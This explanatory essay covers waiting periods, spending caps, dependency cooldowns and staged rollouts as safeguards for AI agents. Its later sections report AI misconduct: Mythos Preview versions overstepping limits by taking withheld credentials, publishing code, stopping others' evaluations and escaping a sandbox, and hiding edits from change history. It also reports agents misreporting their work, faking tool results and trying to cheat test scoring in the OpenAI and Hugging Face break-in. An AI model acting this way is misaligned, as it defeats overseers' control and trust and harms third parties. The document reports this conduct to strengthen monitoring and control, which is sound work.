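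Elsewhere, it did not stop the prices of many individual shares and funds from falling further. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level.

A five-second pause before an agent's action could help if software uses the time to check it, for example by matching each payment to an approved refund. The pause is of almost no use to a human reviewer. If people take four hours on average to respond and there is an 80% chance that someone notices a harmful payout file, the pause would stop about 0.03% of such files.

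Restarting is also riskier for an agent than for a market. When a market reopens, other traders can correct a wrong price. A refund agent that has read the wrong column of a spreadsheet will probably repeat the mistake when it restarts. Its automatic stop should therefore last until a person has found the cause.

Regulators and exchanges have since added longer pauses. In June 2010, the SEC approved rules that halt a stock for five minutes if its price moves 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a two-minute pause outside US trading hours after a move of 3.5% within an hour. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the SEC and the CFTC thought the five-second pause had worked well but could be too short after major news.

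### Whether traders rush as a halt approaches

A limit can change people's behaviour before they reach it. Traders who expect a halt may sell early because they fear they won't be able to sell later, and their selling brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presented a model in which volatility and trading rise sharply as the market nears a halt, and the paper's data supported the model's predictions. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a few stocks that hit their own price ceilings during a market collapse. By one measure, the magnet effect of those ceilings grew sixfold as the market index came within 3% of a market-wide halt.

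Other studies found the reverse. US markets halted four times in March 2020, and research by the WFE, the exchanges' industry body, found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts. Exchanges have an interest in that result, but *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) also found that trading calmed down before prices hit their daily limits. However, *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that China's market-wide halts in January 2016 failed to stabilise the market and contributed to volatility.

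The magnet effect therefore looks like a risk near some thresholds, but not an inevitable result of having one. The threshold's design may affect the risk. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a halt triggered by high volatility has weaker side effects than one triggered by a particular price.

The comparison with agents is loose because an agent has no savings to protect, but the people who use it are more like the traders. If a team's shared budget is nearly gone, each member has a reason to start a large job before the others do. Giving each member a separate allowance within the shared cap would remove most of that incentive.

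### Step limits and spending limits in practice

Many agent developers already use limits, mainly on the number of steps an agent takes and on what its operator pays for the model. These limits stop runaway loops but do little to control harm to others. If the model's work on a $200 refund costs one cent, a $5 budget is enough for 500 refunds, or $100,000. Designers of any kind of cap can learn from how these limits fail.

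Khan collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets, from the public issue trackers of open-source projects and other developer tools. In the most expensive case, a user reported about $2,150 in unintended spending. Another user lost $235 in four days to a loop in Claude Code. Khan searched for such failures, so the collection can't show how common they are. *SPOQ* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating software agents, reports that one runaway agent used about $15 before anyone detected it. It estimates that uncontrolled failures among ten or more agents could cost over $100 an hour.

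Khan also tested several kinds of limit on an agent stuck in a loop of retries, with a budget of two cents.

| Limit | When it stops the agent | Runs over budget, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Step limits in LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | After a set number of steps | 30 with each |
| Cost trackers (LiteLLM and one modelled on AgentGuard) | After a call has taken spending over the budget | 30 with each |
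| Khan's reservation system | Before a call that might exceed the budget | 0 |

Developers use the step limits in LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three popular frameworks for building agents, to control costs, though the limits aren't designed for that. In a related test with a budget of about half a cent, spending under step limits reached roughly 14 times the budget with the most verbose model. The cost trackers' failure is less serious because they let through only one call too many, which would hardly matter with a budget of $100.

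*Agent Contracts* (2026) explains that the trackers are late because a program can't measure how much text a model has processed until the call ends. Limits on steps, calls and elapsed time don't have this problem. To enforce a strict spending limit, the program has to reserve the highest plausible cost before each call and release the unused part afterward.

Khan's default method reserves four to six times the actual cost, so the agent stops early. In one live test with a five-cent budget, the system completed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18, although it had spent only about four cents. The method also can't guarantee that spending stays within the limit when a provider charges for a model's hidden reasoning, since the usual cap on output may not cover that text. Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's own controls for such models.

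A limit on the provider's servers also has the advantage that a faulty agent program can't bypass it. Khan's example is Amazon's Bedrock service, which can cut off access when a session reaches its budget. But Bedrock can't set separate budgets for agents within one session or add up spending across several providers, so a company with many agents may need its own shared limit as well.

Stopping an agent suddenly can waste the work it has done. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) notes that users who hit a provider's limit lose what they have spent on unfinished tasks. *SPOQ* recommends a warning at 80% of the budget, slower work from 90% and a halt at 100%. Operators can also tell the agent how much of its budget is left so it can plan, but *Agent Contracts* warns that agents may ignore this information. So the surrounding program has to enforce the halt.

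Even that program may not work as intended. *Bounded Loops* (2026) presents a system that sets a spending ceiling before each run. Its developers found that the enforcement was defective, although everything an operator could inspect looked correct. They could have found the defect earlier by asking which test would fail if someone deleted the enforcement code. The refund company can run a similar check by setting the cap to $1 in its test system and asking the agent for a $200 refund, which the system should refuse.

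## Waiting periods for new models and new tools

A waiting period for a new model or tool helps only if somebody learns something in the meantime. The operator can test the model or tool, or let other people use it first and see what goes wrong.

A developer that has just trained a model has to rely on testing, because nobody else has the model yet. A company that installs a published tool can test it and also wait to see what problems other users report.

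### Twenty-four hours with Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2026, Anthropic kept the first usable version of Claude Mythos Preview out of its internal agent tools for 24 hours, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). The model had improved so much during training that Anthropic worried a misaligned version, one with aims its developers didn't intend, could act against the company from inside. Previously, staff could run an early version of a model in agents such as Claude Code, on the company's own systems, as soon as checks during training suggested it was ready.

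Only a small testing group had access. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They included:

| Assessment | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| A large automated audit of the model's behaviour | Misbehaviour in simulated situations |
| The same audit with the model's awareness of being tested suppressed | Good behaviour that depends on suspecting a test |
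| Tests of skills for evading safeguards | An ability to act without a monitor noticing |
| Checks for "sandbagging" | Deliberately poor results on tests of dangerous abilities |
| Tests of reasoning without written steps | How much the model can work out invisibly |
| A replay of one week of real staff requests to coding agents | Misbehaviour in ordinary work |
| A review of recent behaviour in training | Bad habits the model had already shown |
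| Improvised attacks by security specialists | Willingness to steal cryptographic keys or the model's own weights, the numbers that define it |

The team combined the results into one recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before they lifted the block. The block amounted to an approval rule because it didn't end automatically after 24 hours.

The team found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing aims of its own, and recommended going ahead. The model refused to help steal weights or keys when the security specialists pressured it. In one test, the operator gave the model malicious instructions, and it told the user about them instead of following them.

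Some results were less reassuring. The model was clearly better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without alerting a monitor. It could also reason more without writing anything down, which makes hidden scheming more plausible. It sometimes reported steps it hadn't carried out, or submitted mathematical proofs it knew were wrong. Anthropic judged that the model's competence made such behaviour harder, but still possible, to spot. It opened the model to internal use on 24 February.

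### What the 24 hours missed

Over the following weeks, Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. Early versions of the model searched the memory of running programs and found credentials that the company had withheld, including some for messaging and source control. One version published internal code on a public web page against the user's wishes. Another was asked to stop one evaluation but shut down every user's similar evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful.

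In a few cases, the model appeared to hide what it had done. It once found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then made sure the edits wouldn't show up in the change history. In a later test, a simulated user asked an early version to escape from a sandbox and notify the researcher. It did so, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites.

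Anthropic's conclusion is that the 24-hour window caught none of the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only in monitored internal use. The company hadn't known how risky the early versions were when it first deployed them. It gives three reasons:

- **Long sessions and rare behaviour.** The automated auditor finds it hard to fake a very long working session convincingly. Many of the worst behaviours are also rare, so testers need a great many sessions to see one.
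- **Too few users.** Keeping access to a small group limits the damage, but it also limits the variety of situations the model meets.
- **Too little time.** With only 24 hours, the team concentrated on the most blatant failures.

More time would directly solve only the last of these problems. Testers could run more sessions in two weeks than in a day, but repeating sessions that are too short or unrealistic won't reveal what the model does in the eighth hour of a real task. A small group's size would also still limit how much it could test in two weeks.

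Rarity alone makes these behaviors hard to catch in testing. Automated monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's monitored responses. Attempts to cover something up appeared in fewer than one in a million Claude Code sessions. A day of testing can easily include no examples of either, for statistical reasons that a later section explains.

There had been hints in training episodes, where the model tried to get around network restrictions about 0.05% of the time, usually to download something that would make the task easier, and succeeded about 0.01% of the time. Anthropic had noticed loosely similar behaviour during training and was concerned, but couldn't tell whether it would carry over to real work. A longer wait helps if someone uses it to turn such a hint into a specific test, for example by giving the model a task it can't finish without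 a missing credential and watching whether it looks for one.

Preparation matters as much as the length of the wait. In a later review, Anthropic concluded that it should have rehearsed the tests on an even earlier version to find faults in the tests. If a team spends six hours of a 24-hour window repairing its test software, it has 18 hours left for testing. Anthropic is also building more tests that run inside the agent programs its staff use.

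Anthropic still considers the 24-hour window worthwhile, and its case is reasonable. If the model had been willing to steal its own weights when asked, a day would probably have been enough to find out. But finding no problems in that time was much weaker evidence about long, unsupervised tasks, which worried the company most.

### Learning from monitored use

Anthropic learned a lot from the incidents after 24 February. In response, it changed the model's training several times and added new safeguards against unauthorised data transfers. Nearly all the significant incidents, including all of the most severe, involved earlier versions. By the time Anthropic published the system card on 7 April, its staff had been using versions of the model for six weeks. Partners who received the final version benefited because Anthropic's own staff had encountered problems first.

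Anthropic learned this from incidents on its own systems. The interrupted evaluations could be rerun, but the published code could not be made secret again. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) notes that staff used the model widely, with and without frequent human involvement, though the model had no permission to manage access controls. The company also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing the model. It judged that these errors posed little danger this time, but that more capable models would require greater rigour. Developers can therefore also use a waiting period to test the safeguards around a model, for instance by checking that the monitor raises an alarm when it should.

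Anthropic said it would repeat the exercise for future models, but its later system cards make it hard to judge how that has gone. Unlike the April card, neither the June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 nor the September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 has a separate section on a window before internal use.

The September card shows that monitored use still revealed problems. Internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with their permission checks switched off. These behaviours occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and the model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task. An outside tester also saw it exploit a sandbox flaw to read files it shouldn't have been able to reach, which Anthropic rated as low severity.

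### Waiting before a model helps to build its successor

A waiting period can also apply to only one use of a model. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving future models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this an experiment and said the wait may get longer.

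The main purpose of waiting periods is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. Amodei argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The newspaper also reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

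*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require a longer wait. The legislation would be built on five principles, one of which is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The wait would apply to a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" and start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, though a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. The Straits Times points out that Anthropic's own 14-day wait is much shorter, and attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors.

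How much such a wait slows research depends on how much better the new model is. Researchers can go on using the old model in the meantime. Suppose they work r times as fast with the new model as with the old one. In a wait of W days, they then do work that would have taken W/r days with the new model, so they lose

W × (1 − 1/r) days

If the new model makes work 10% faster, a 14-day wait sets work back by about 1.3 days. If it makes work three times as fast, the same wait sets it back by about 9.3 days, and a 60-day wait by 40. The rule therefore causes little delay while progress is gradual and the most when a new model is a big jump, which is when a developer has most reason to be careful. These figures are for a single model, and the delays add up if every new model has to wait.

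Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have modelled the whole process. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the results, which are medians with wide uncertainty:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

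Lifland welcomes both waits, partly because the 14-day one lets a company practise the technique. But he wants a longer period and thinks even 60 to 90 days would slow AI progress much less than is needed. The estimate for the legal wait assumes, generously by his own account, that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei's wording might exclude small improvements. Ten successive improvements of 10% each would make a model about 2.6 times as good on the same measure, but none of them may count as "significantly greater". To account for such gradual gains, a regulator would have to compare each model with the last one that completed a wait, rather than with its immediate predecessor.

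Neither rule guarantees that anyone learns anything during the wait. The same proposed law would also require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, who could use the time. Fourteen days would be long enough to run the rehearsals and long sessions that Anthropic missed in February. The published restriction covers only research on future models, so a new model could still do other work on the company's systems during the wait. That work would give the company more varied evidence than a small test group could, but the wait wouldn't protect the systems the model was using.

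### Dependency cooldowns

Programmers have a simpler waiting period for new software. Most programs depend on packages, ready-made code that anyone can download from a public registry. In a supply-chain attack, someone adds malicious code to a package to compromise everyone who installs it. Typically the attacker steals a maintainer's password and publishes a new version of a trusted package.

A dependency cooldown prevents a computer from installing any package version younger than a set age, such as seven days. The package manager, the program that installs packages, checks the registry for each version's release date and picks the newest version that is old enough. If other people discover a malicious version within the week and the registry removes it, a computer with the cooldown never installs it.

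In a November 2025 blog post, *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, the security engineer William Woodruff estimated how long the malicious versions in ten supply-chain attacks were available before people caught them. Eight were available for less than a week, most of them for only hours. A malicious version of Kong's Ingress Controller, which manages network traffic, lasted about ten days, and a backdoor in xz-utils, a set of compression tools, lasted about five weeks. A seven-day cooldown would have stopped eight of the ten attacks, and a 14-day cooldown would have stopped nine.

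Ten attacks is a small sample, and it includes only attacks that somebody discovered. If some malicious packages are still undetected, the true success rate of a cooldown is lower. Still, the rule takes almost no effort to set up, and the user doesn't have to recognise an attack.

Package managers adopted the idea quickly. The JavaScript package managers pnpm and Yarn added a minimum-age setting in September 2025, and Bun added one in October. The Python tool uv began accepting a relative age, such as "seven days", in December, and npm, the standard JavaScript package manager, added a minimum-age setting in February 2026. These settings were optional at first, so they protected only people who switched them on.

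### If everybody waits

The obvious objection to a cooldown is that people who wait stay safe by free-riding on those who install the new version first and suffer the consequences. If everybody waited a week, the attack would begin a week later.

Supporters reply that attacks are discovered mainly by security companies rather than victims. These companies scan new packages as soon as they appear and compete to announce what they find. In September 2025, an attacker tricked the maintainer of chalk, debug and other very popular JavaScript packages and published malicious versions. Aikido, a security company, noticed them through its automatic feed of new releases, and they were gone within hours. A cooldown gives such companies time to check a package, and they don't need anyone to install it first.

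A small model shows how much depends on these scanners. Suppose users would discover a malicious version at an average rate of u per day if they all installed it at once, a share w of them wait, and scanners discover it at a rate of v per day. If discoveries happen at random, the chance that somebody has found the problem by day D is

1 − exp(−(v + (1 − w)u)D)

With invented rates of u = 1 and, where there are scanners, v = 0.5, a seven-day cooldown works out as follows:

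| Share of users who wait | Found within 7 days, without scanners | Found within 7 days, with scanners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 50% | 98.5% |
| All | 0% | 97% |

The objection is correct if only users find problems, but it is much weaker if scanners are reasonably good. Scanners catch some problems better than others. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the xz-utils backdoor in March 2024 because logins on his test machine were taking about half a second too long. The attacker had hidden the code carefully, and no scanner had flagged it. For attacks like that one, v is close to zero, and somebody has to run the software to find the problem.

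An attacker who knows about cooldowns can also write code that does nothing for its first month, so users are less likely to notice anything in time. Staying inactive doesn't help against a scanner that reads the code, so the attacker has to hide the code as well.

### Security fixes that arrive late

New versions also fix security flaws, and a cooldown delays those fixes. In December 2025, the developers of React, a popular library for building websites, announced a severe flaw that let attackers run their own code on some servers. Attackers were trying to exploit it within hours. A company that waited a week to install the fix would have left any affected servers vulnerable in the meantime.

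Urgent fixes should be exempt from the waiting period. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, applies its cooldown to ordinary updates but not to security updates. The exemption should depend on an independent notice that the old version has a flaw. If publishers could exempt a new version by calling it a security fix, attackers would do the same with malicious versions.

A rough calculation can help in choosing the length of a cooldown. Suppose a company that never waits has a 2% chance each year of installing a malicious version. Suppose it also needs five urgent fixes a year, and each day a fix is delayed carries a 0.1% chance of a break-in. These numbers are invented, but the share of attacks avoided comes from Woodruff's ten cases, seven of which ended within a day. The table shows the changes in yearly risk, in percentage points, if an exemption covers four in five urgent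 fixes.

| Cooldown | Risk of malicious versions falls by | Risk from late fixes rises by, no exemption | Risk from late fixes rises by, with exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 7 days | 1.6 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| 14 days | 1.8 | 7.0 | 1.4 |

A week's cooldown does more harm than good here unless there is an exemption. With an exemption, all three lengths are worthwhile, and one day is best because most of the attacks ended quickly. A company that faces more careful attackers, or whose software isn't reachable from the internet, has good reason to wait longer.

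### When an agent installs a new tool

Agents make this problem more pressing because a coding agent may install several packages during one task without anyone looking at them, and the tools agents use are often packages from public registries too.

Suppose the refund company wants its agent to email customers when their money is on its way. A package that let agents send email through a service called Postmark worked normally until September 2025, when a new version added a malicious line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address. The security company Koi exposed it about a week later, so a 14-day cooldown would have helped, but a seven-day one might only just have been long enough.

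The refund company could also have found the extra recipient itself on the first day by running the tool in a sandbox with invented customers and comparing the emails the agent requested with those the tool tried to send. The same test would miss a tool that starts copying emails only after a month or only when it handles real addresses. People who read the code are more likely to catch that kind of tool.

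The company also can't learn from other people's experience how the tool will work with its own agent, which can read customers' payment records and may be able to submit payout files. The company has to test the two together itself, including what happens when a customer's reply contains hidden instructions.

The company can test the new version in a sandbox while it waits for it to reach the minimum age, so the total wait is the longer of the two periods, not their sum. If the tests take three days and the minimum age is seven days, testing adds no delay.

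The cooldown has to cover every way the agent can get software. If it is only a setting in the package manager, an agent blocked by it might change the setting or download the code from another site, much as early versions of Mythos Preview looked for other routes when blocked. The company can enforce the cooldown more safely by keeping its own copy of the registry, offering only versions that are old enough, and blocking the agent's access to other sources. A person can still approve urgent exceptions.

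Each update should start a new waiting period, because the Postmark package became dangerous through an update. Waiting periods are harder to apply to a tool that runs on someone else's server, because the owner can change it at any time without publishing a new version that the company could delay. The company can store a copy of the tool's description and block the tool when the description changes, but it can't see changes to the tool's code. A hosted tool therefore needs a narrower credential than a tool the company runs itself.

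The refund company needs a similar routine for a new model from an outside provider. If the provider still offers the old model, the company can keep using it for two weeks while other customers report problems with the new one. Meanwhile, it can copy a method from Anthropic's 24-hour period by replaying last week's refund requests to the new model in a sandbox and reviewing every case where the two models disagree. It can also retune its monitors for the new model.

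## Moving an agent from a sandbox to live systems

The first time an agent issues a real refund, it is doing something new, however long the company has tested it in a sandbox. The company can work up to that point by giving the agent a little more access at a time and checking for faults before each increase.

### Five stages

| Stage | What the company can learn | What it can't see yet | What should stop the next step |
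|---|---|---|---|
| **Isolated sandbox** with invented customers | Basic mistakes, and how the agent reacts to a failed tool or a hidden instruction | How the agent copes with real records | An unexplained wrong payment, or any attempt to leave the sandbox |
| **Read-only access** to live data | Whether the agent understands real orders and emails | What it would do about them | The agent opens records that its task doesn't require |
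| **Logged proposals**, which software records but doesn't carry out | How the agent's decisions compare with those of staff | What happens after a payment | A seriously wrong proposal that nobody can explain |
| **A small share of live work** | Effects on real customers and accounts | Rare faults, and problems that appear only at full volume | More errors than staff make, or an error that no alarm caught |
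| **Full use** | Some of the rare faults | Slow harm that nobody measures | The same signs, which should now send the agent back a stage |

A sandbox can contain the same mistake as the agent's tools, so tests may not reveal it. Suppose the refund tool and the test payment system both count in cents, but the live system expects dollars. A $200 refund would pass every test and then pay out $20,000 in the live system. In comments to the US standards agency NIST, AWS (2021) describes how it checks its own software for such errors. Its quick early tests use simulated versions of other services, and later tests call the real ones to check whether the simulations were right. The last test environment copies the live one as closely as possible, including its alarms.

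Even with read-only access, an agent can leak real customers' details, and customers' emails may contain an attacker's instructions. During this stage, the company should stop the agent from sending anything out and show it only the records needed for refunds.

In the third stage, staff keep handling refunds while software records what the agent would have done. *Amazon Profiler and AWS CodeGuru Profiler* describes an Amazon team that similarly copied live traffic into a test environment to catch problems before customers did. Someone has to judge each disagreement between the agent and the staff, because the staff may be wrong. The software must also return a result after each request the agent makes. If it reports success, the agent's later steps will depend on a payment that never happened. If it reports that nothing happened, the agent may repeat the request and fill the log with duplicates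 that live use wouldn't produce.

When the agent starts issuing live refunds, the company should assign customers to it at random, since a week of easy cases reveals little. The company also needs a separate alarm for complaints about the agent's refunds. Suppose customers complain about 1% of the refunds that staff issue and 10% of those that the agent issues. If the agent handles 5% of refunds, the overall complaint rate rises only to 1.45%, which is too low to trigger an alarm set at 2%. AWS has the same problem when it tries new software on a small part of a service, so it also measures that part separately.

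Even after the agent is fully deployed, the refund company needs to be able to switch it off quickly. AWS recommends feature flags, which are settings that turn off a new feature without reinstalling the old software. The company can use the same kind of setting for its agent, as long as it still has people who can process refunds.

### Observation times in software deployment

Software engineers have worked out how long to watch each stage of a rollout before starting the next, a period AWS calls "bake time". AWS first sends a change to "one box", such as a single server, which typically handles at most 10% of the requests in its area. It then sends the change to a quiet region, then a busy one, and finally several regions at a time.

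| Step | Minimum time before the next step |
|---|---|
| One box | 1 hour |
| First region, with few requests | 12 hours |
| Each later group of regions | 2 to 4 hours |

Each group starts with its own one-box test. A typical change takes four or five business days to reach every region, and the long wait comes early, when engineers know least about the change. The second region is deliberately a busy one, so that customers are likely to use all the new code. An agent's operator could likewise run the agent for a few quiet days, then give it a busy, varied workload before expanding further.

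Each step may require a minimum number of requests as well as a waiting period, for example 100 requests of a particular kind, because an hour in which nobody uses a feature provides no evidence about whether it works. If an alarm goes off, the system automatically restores the old version, often before the engineer on call has started work on the problem. AWS also avoids starting these rollouts at night, at weekends and on holidays, when engineers take longer to respond, and many of its teams also avoid Fridays.

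A delay achieves little without good detection. CloudKitchens' *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* describes a system that rolled out changes to three regions, with a 60-minute delay between regions. Engineers could stop a rollout if they saw trouble in the first region, which carried about a third of the traffic, but many bad changes still went unnoticed until they reached the third region.

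AWS's times are too short for most agents because a refund company handles far fewer cases and errors take longer to surface. Suppose the company issues R refunds a day, the agent handles a share s of them, and the company wants to observe n refunds. If errors take up to d days to come to light, the stage should last

n/(sR) + d days

By then, the agent will have issued n + sRd refunds. With 40 refunds a day, 100 to observe and a week for customers to complain, the options are:

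| Agent's share | Length of the stage | Refunds issued by the end | Their value at $200 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57 days | 114 | $22,800 |
| 25% | 17 days | 170 | $34,000 |
| 100% | 9.5 days | 380 | $76,000 |

Raising the share from 5% to 25% saves 40 days and exposes only 56 more refunds, so a very small share is a poor choice for a company with few customers. Whether 100 refunds are enough depends on how rare the feared error is.

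Switching off an agent doesn't bring back money it has sent, so the live stages still need holds and caps.

When AWS has to release an urgent fix faster, it shortens the waits but keeps every step. Its most senior engineers examine the change while the team watches the rollout.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's security software, which runs on its customers' computers, crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and reversed it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. It still took ten days for about 99% of installations of the affected kind to come back online.

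CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of detection rule introduced that February. The rules had 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values to compare with them. In the tests and the first four releases, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the software never looked for the missing value. In July, a new rule required a specific value in that field, so the software tried to read the missing value and crashed Windows.

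Four clean releases over four and a half months were no evidence about this fault, because none of them could have triggered it. Similarly, if a refund agent has only handled dollars, its record doesn't show whether it can handle refunds in yen. The program that checked CrowdStrike's rules before release also missed the fault, because it too assumed that the software would supply 21 values.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its software in stages. Its own staff installed them first, then early adopters, and other customers could stay one or two versions behind. The company didn't do this for detection rules, which it designed for responding quickly to new threats. Computers crashed almost as soon as they received the faulty rule, so a short trial on a few machines would very probably have exposed the problem. The trial would have slightly delayed protection against new attacks.

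Afterwards, CrowdStrike began releasing the rules in stages too. Each new rule now goes to a small test group and then to progressively larger groups, with a pause between stages to collect data on its effects. Customers can also choose when and where to receive updates.

An agent's equivalents of these rules include its instructions, tool descriptions and spending limits, and changing any of them can change what the agent does. A company may put a new model through every stage, yet change one of these for all customers at once. AWS sends changes in settings through the same kind of staged process as new code, which is safer.

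### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a sandbox broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

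The isolation failed, and agents that should have worked alone communicated with one another and reached the internet. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file. |
| 26 May | Agents gain internet access that OpenAI didn't intend. Around this time, an internal team notices both the messages and the access. |
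| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run, and those on call advise that the run needn't stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken control of an internal service. They take it offline and then rebuild it. |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
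| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert at 12:03 UTC and starts stopping the runs at 17:37. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in. |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the days of the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. They were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

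Three investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which sometimes made mistakes. Their remit did not cover the events of May, OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the account of the early warning signs comes from OpenAI.

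Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company detected and analysed the attack largely with AI tools. According to SecurityBrief UK, these tools separate important signals from routine activity, and linking several signals exposed the break-in. METR's evidence supports Hugging Face's statement that it cut off the agents on 13 July. OpenAI's alert came six days later and concerned activity in its own systems.

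### Whether time was lacking

The break-in came about 46 days after the internal team's observation and 14 days after the June alert, so OpenAI had plenty of time to intervene. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, although colleagues had seen agents using it in May. The staff who investigated the June alert found the message board but let the run continue. In the earlier formula, the delay D was long, but the chance q that someone would notice the problem and decide to act was low, so another month would probably have changed little.

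Monitoring was also incomplete. OpenAI already had software that read the written reasoning of many of its models, but did not use it in these evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved some of its monitoring with hindsight from this case. An early alert also helps only if it leads to a different decision from the one in June.

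The restart on 7 July deserves as much attention as the missed alerts. Staff had removed exposed credentials and blocked the routes they knew about, but the model still tended to look for new ones. In one of the training runs that produced it, the model had probed its surroundings increasingly often and was rewarded for some of these attempts. Agents reached the internet again about a day after the evaluations resumed. A longer pause would have helped only if someone had used it to investigate why the agents had attacked the service. Before restarting, a company should be able to explain the agents' behaviour and show that it has repaired the damage.

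At other moments, time was short. After running their first command on a Hugging Face server, the agents took less than 13 hours to gain extensive control over several groups of machines. On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and OpenAI's first stop. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as credentials, in OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI has since announced changes to both monitoring and escalation:

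- Its monitors must cover all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.
- The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity.
- After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
- Clearer rules will determine who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

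The pause rule makes stopping the default when staff are unsure. In June, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new rule, staff would have had to show that the alert was false to keep it running, and tracing real activity to a known test wouldn't have been enough. If the rule had applied on 19 July and everyone had met both limits, the activity would have stopped by about 13:03, before the agents read the secrets at 14:43. The rule covers only the most severe alerts, so it still depends on a person or system classifying them correctly. OpenAI is also working on software to end evaluations when nobody answers.

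OpenAI also strengthened its sandboxes and added separate layers of network control so that one failure shouldn't open a path to the internet. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold while it tested the safeguards on smaller runs.

### Why a sandbox needs monitoring

An agent in a sandbox already has permissions, although a sandbox is usually the first stage because people assume that nothing the agent does there matters. The agent may be allowed to run programs, install software, store files and submit answers. Each of these permissions connects it to a system that someone else maintains, and any of those systems may have a flaw that lets the agent reach more than the sandbox was meant to allow.

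OpenAI's sandbox was connected to a service that supplied software packages. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that this meant the environment wasn't truly sealed. Khlaaf, who once audited systems like those in nuclear plants, contrasts it with how such plants physically disconnect critical computers from the internet. A coding agent often needs packages to do its work, so its operator may not be able to physically disconnect it. The operator can still supply a fixed copy of the packages and remove every connection the test doesn't require.

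Because people trust a sandbox, it can become the least supervised stage. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully monitored its coding agents at work, while models under evaluation ran on a separate system without monitoring by default. These evaluations also lacked the instructions and automated reviewers that customers' agents have. In a later test, OpenAI found that its usual instructions and surrounding program could make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times rarer. Evaluators have good reason to leave out such safeguards when measuring the worst a model can do, but the sandbox then has to contain the model without them.

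Monitoring the boundary means recording every connection that leaves the sandbox, using a system the agent can't change. The agent's own record isn't enough, because METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had faked the result of a tool call, usually as a small experiment. OpenAI reports that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see, but the attempts themselves are reason enough to keep an independent record.

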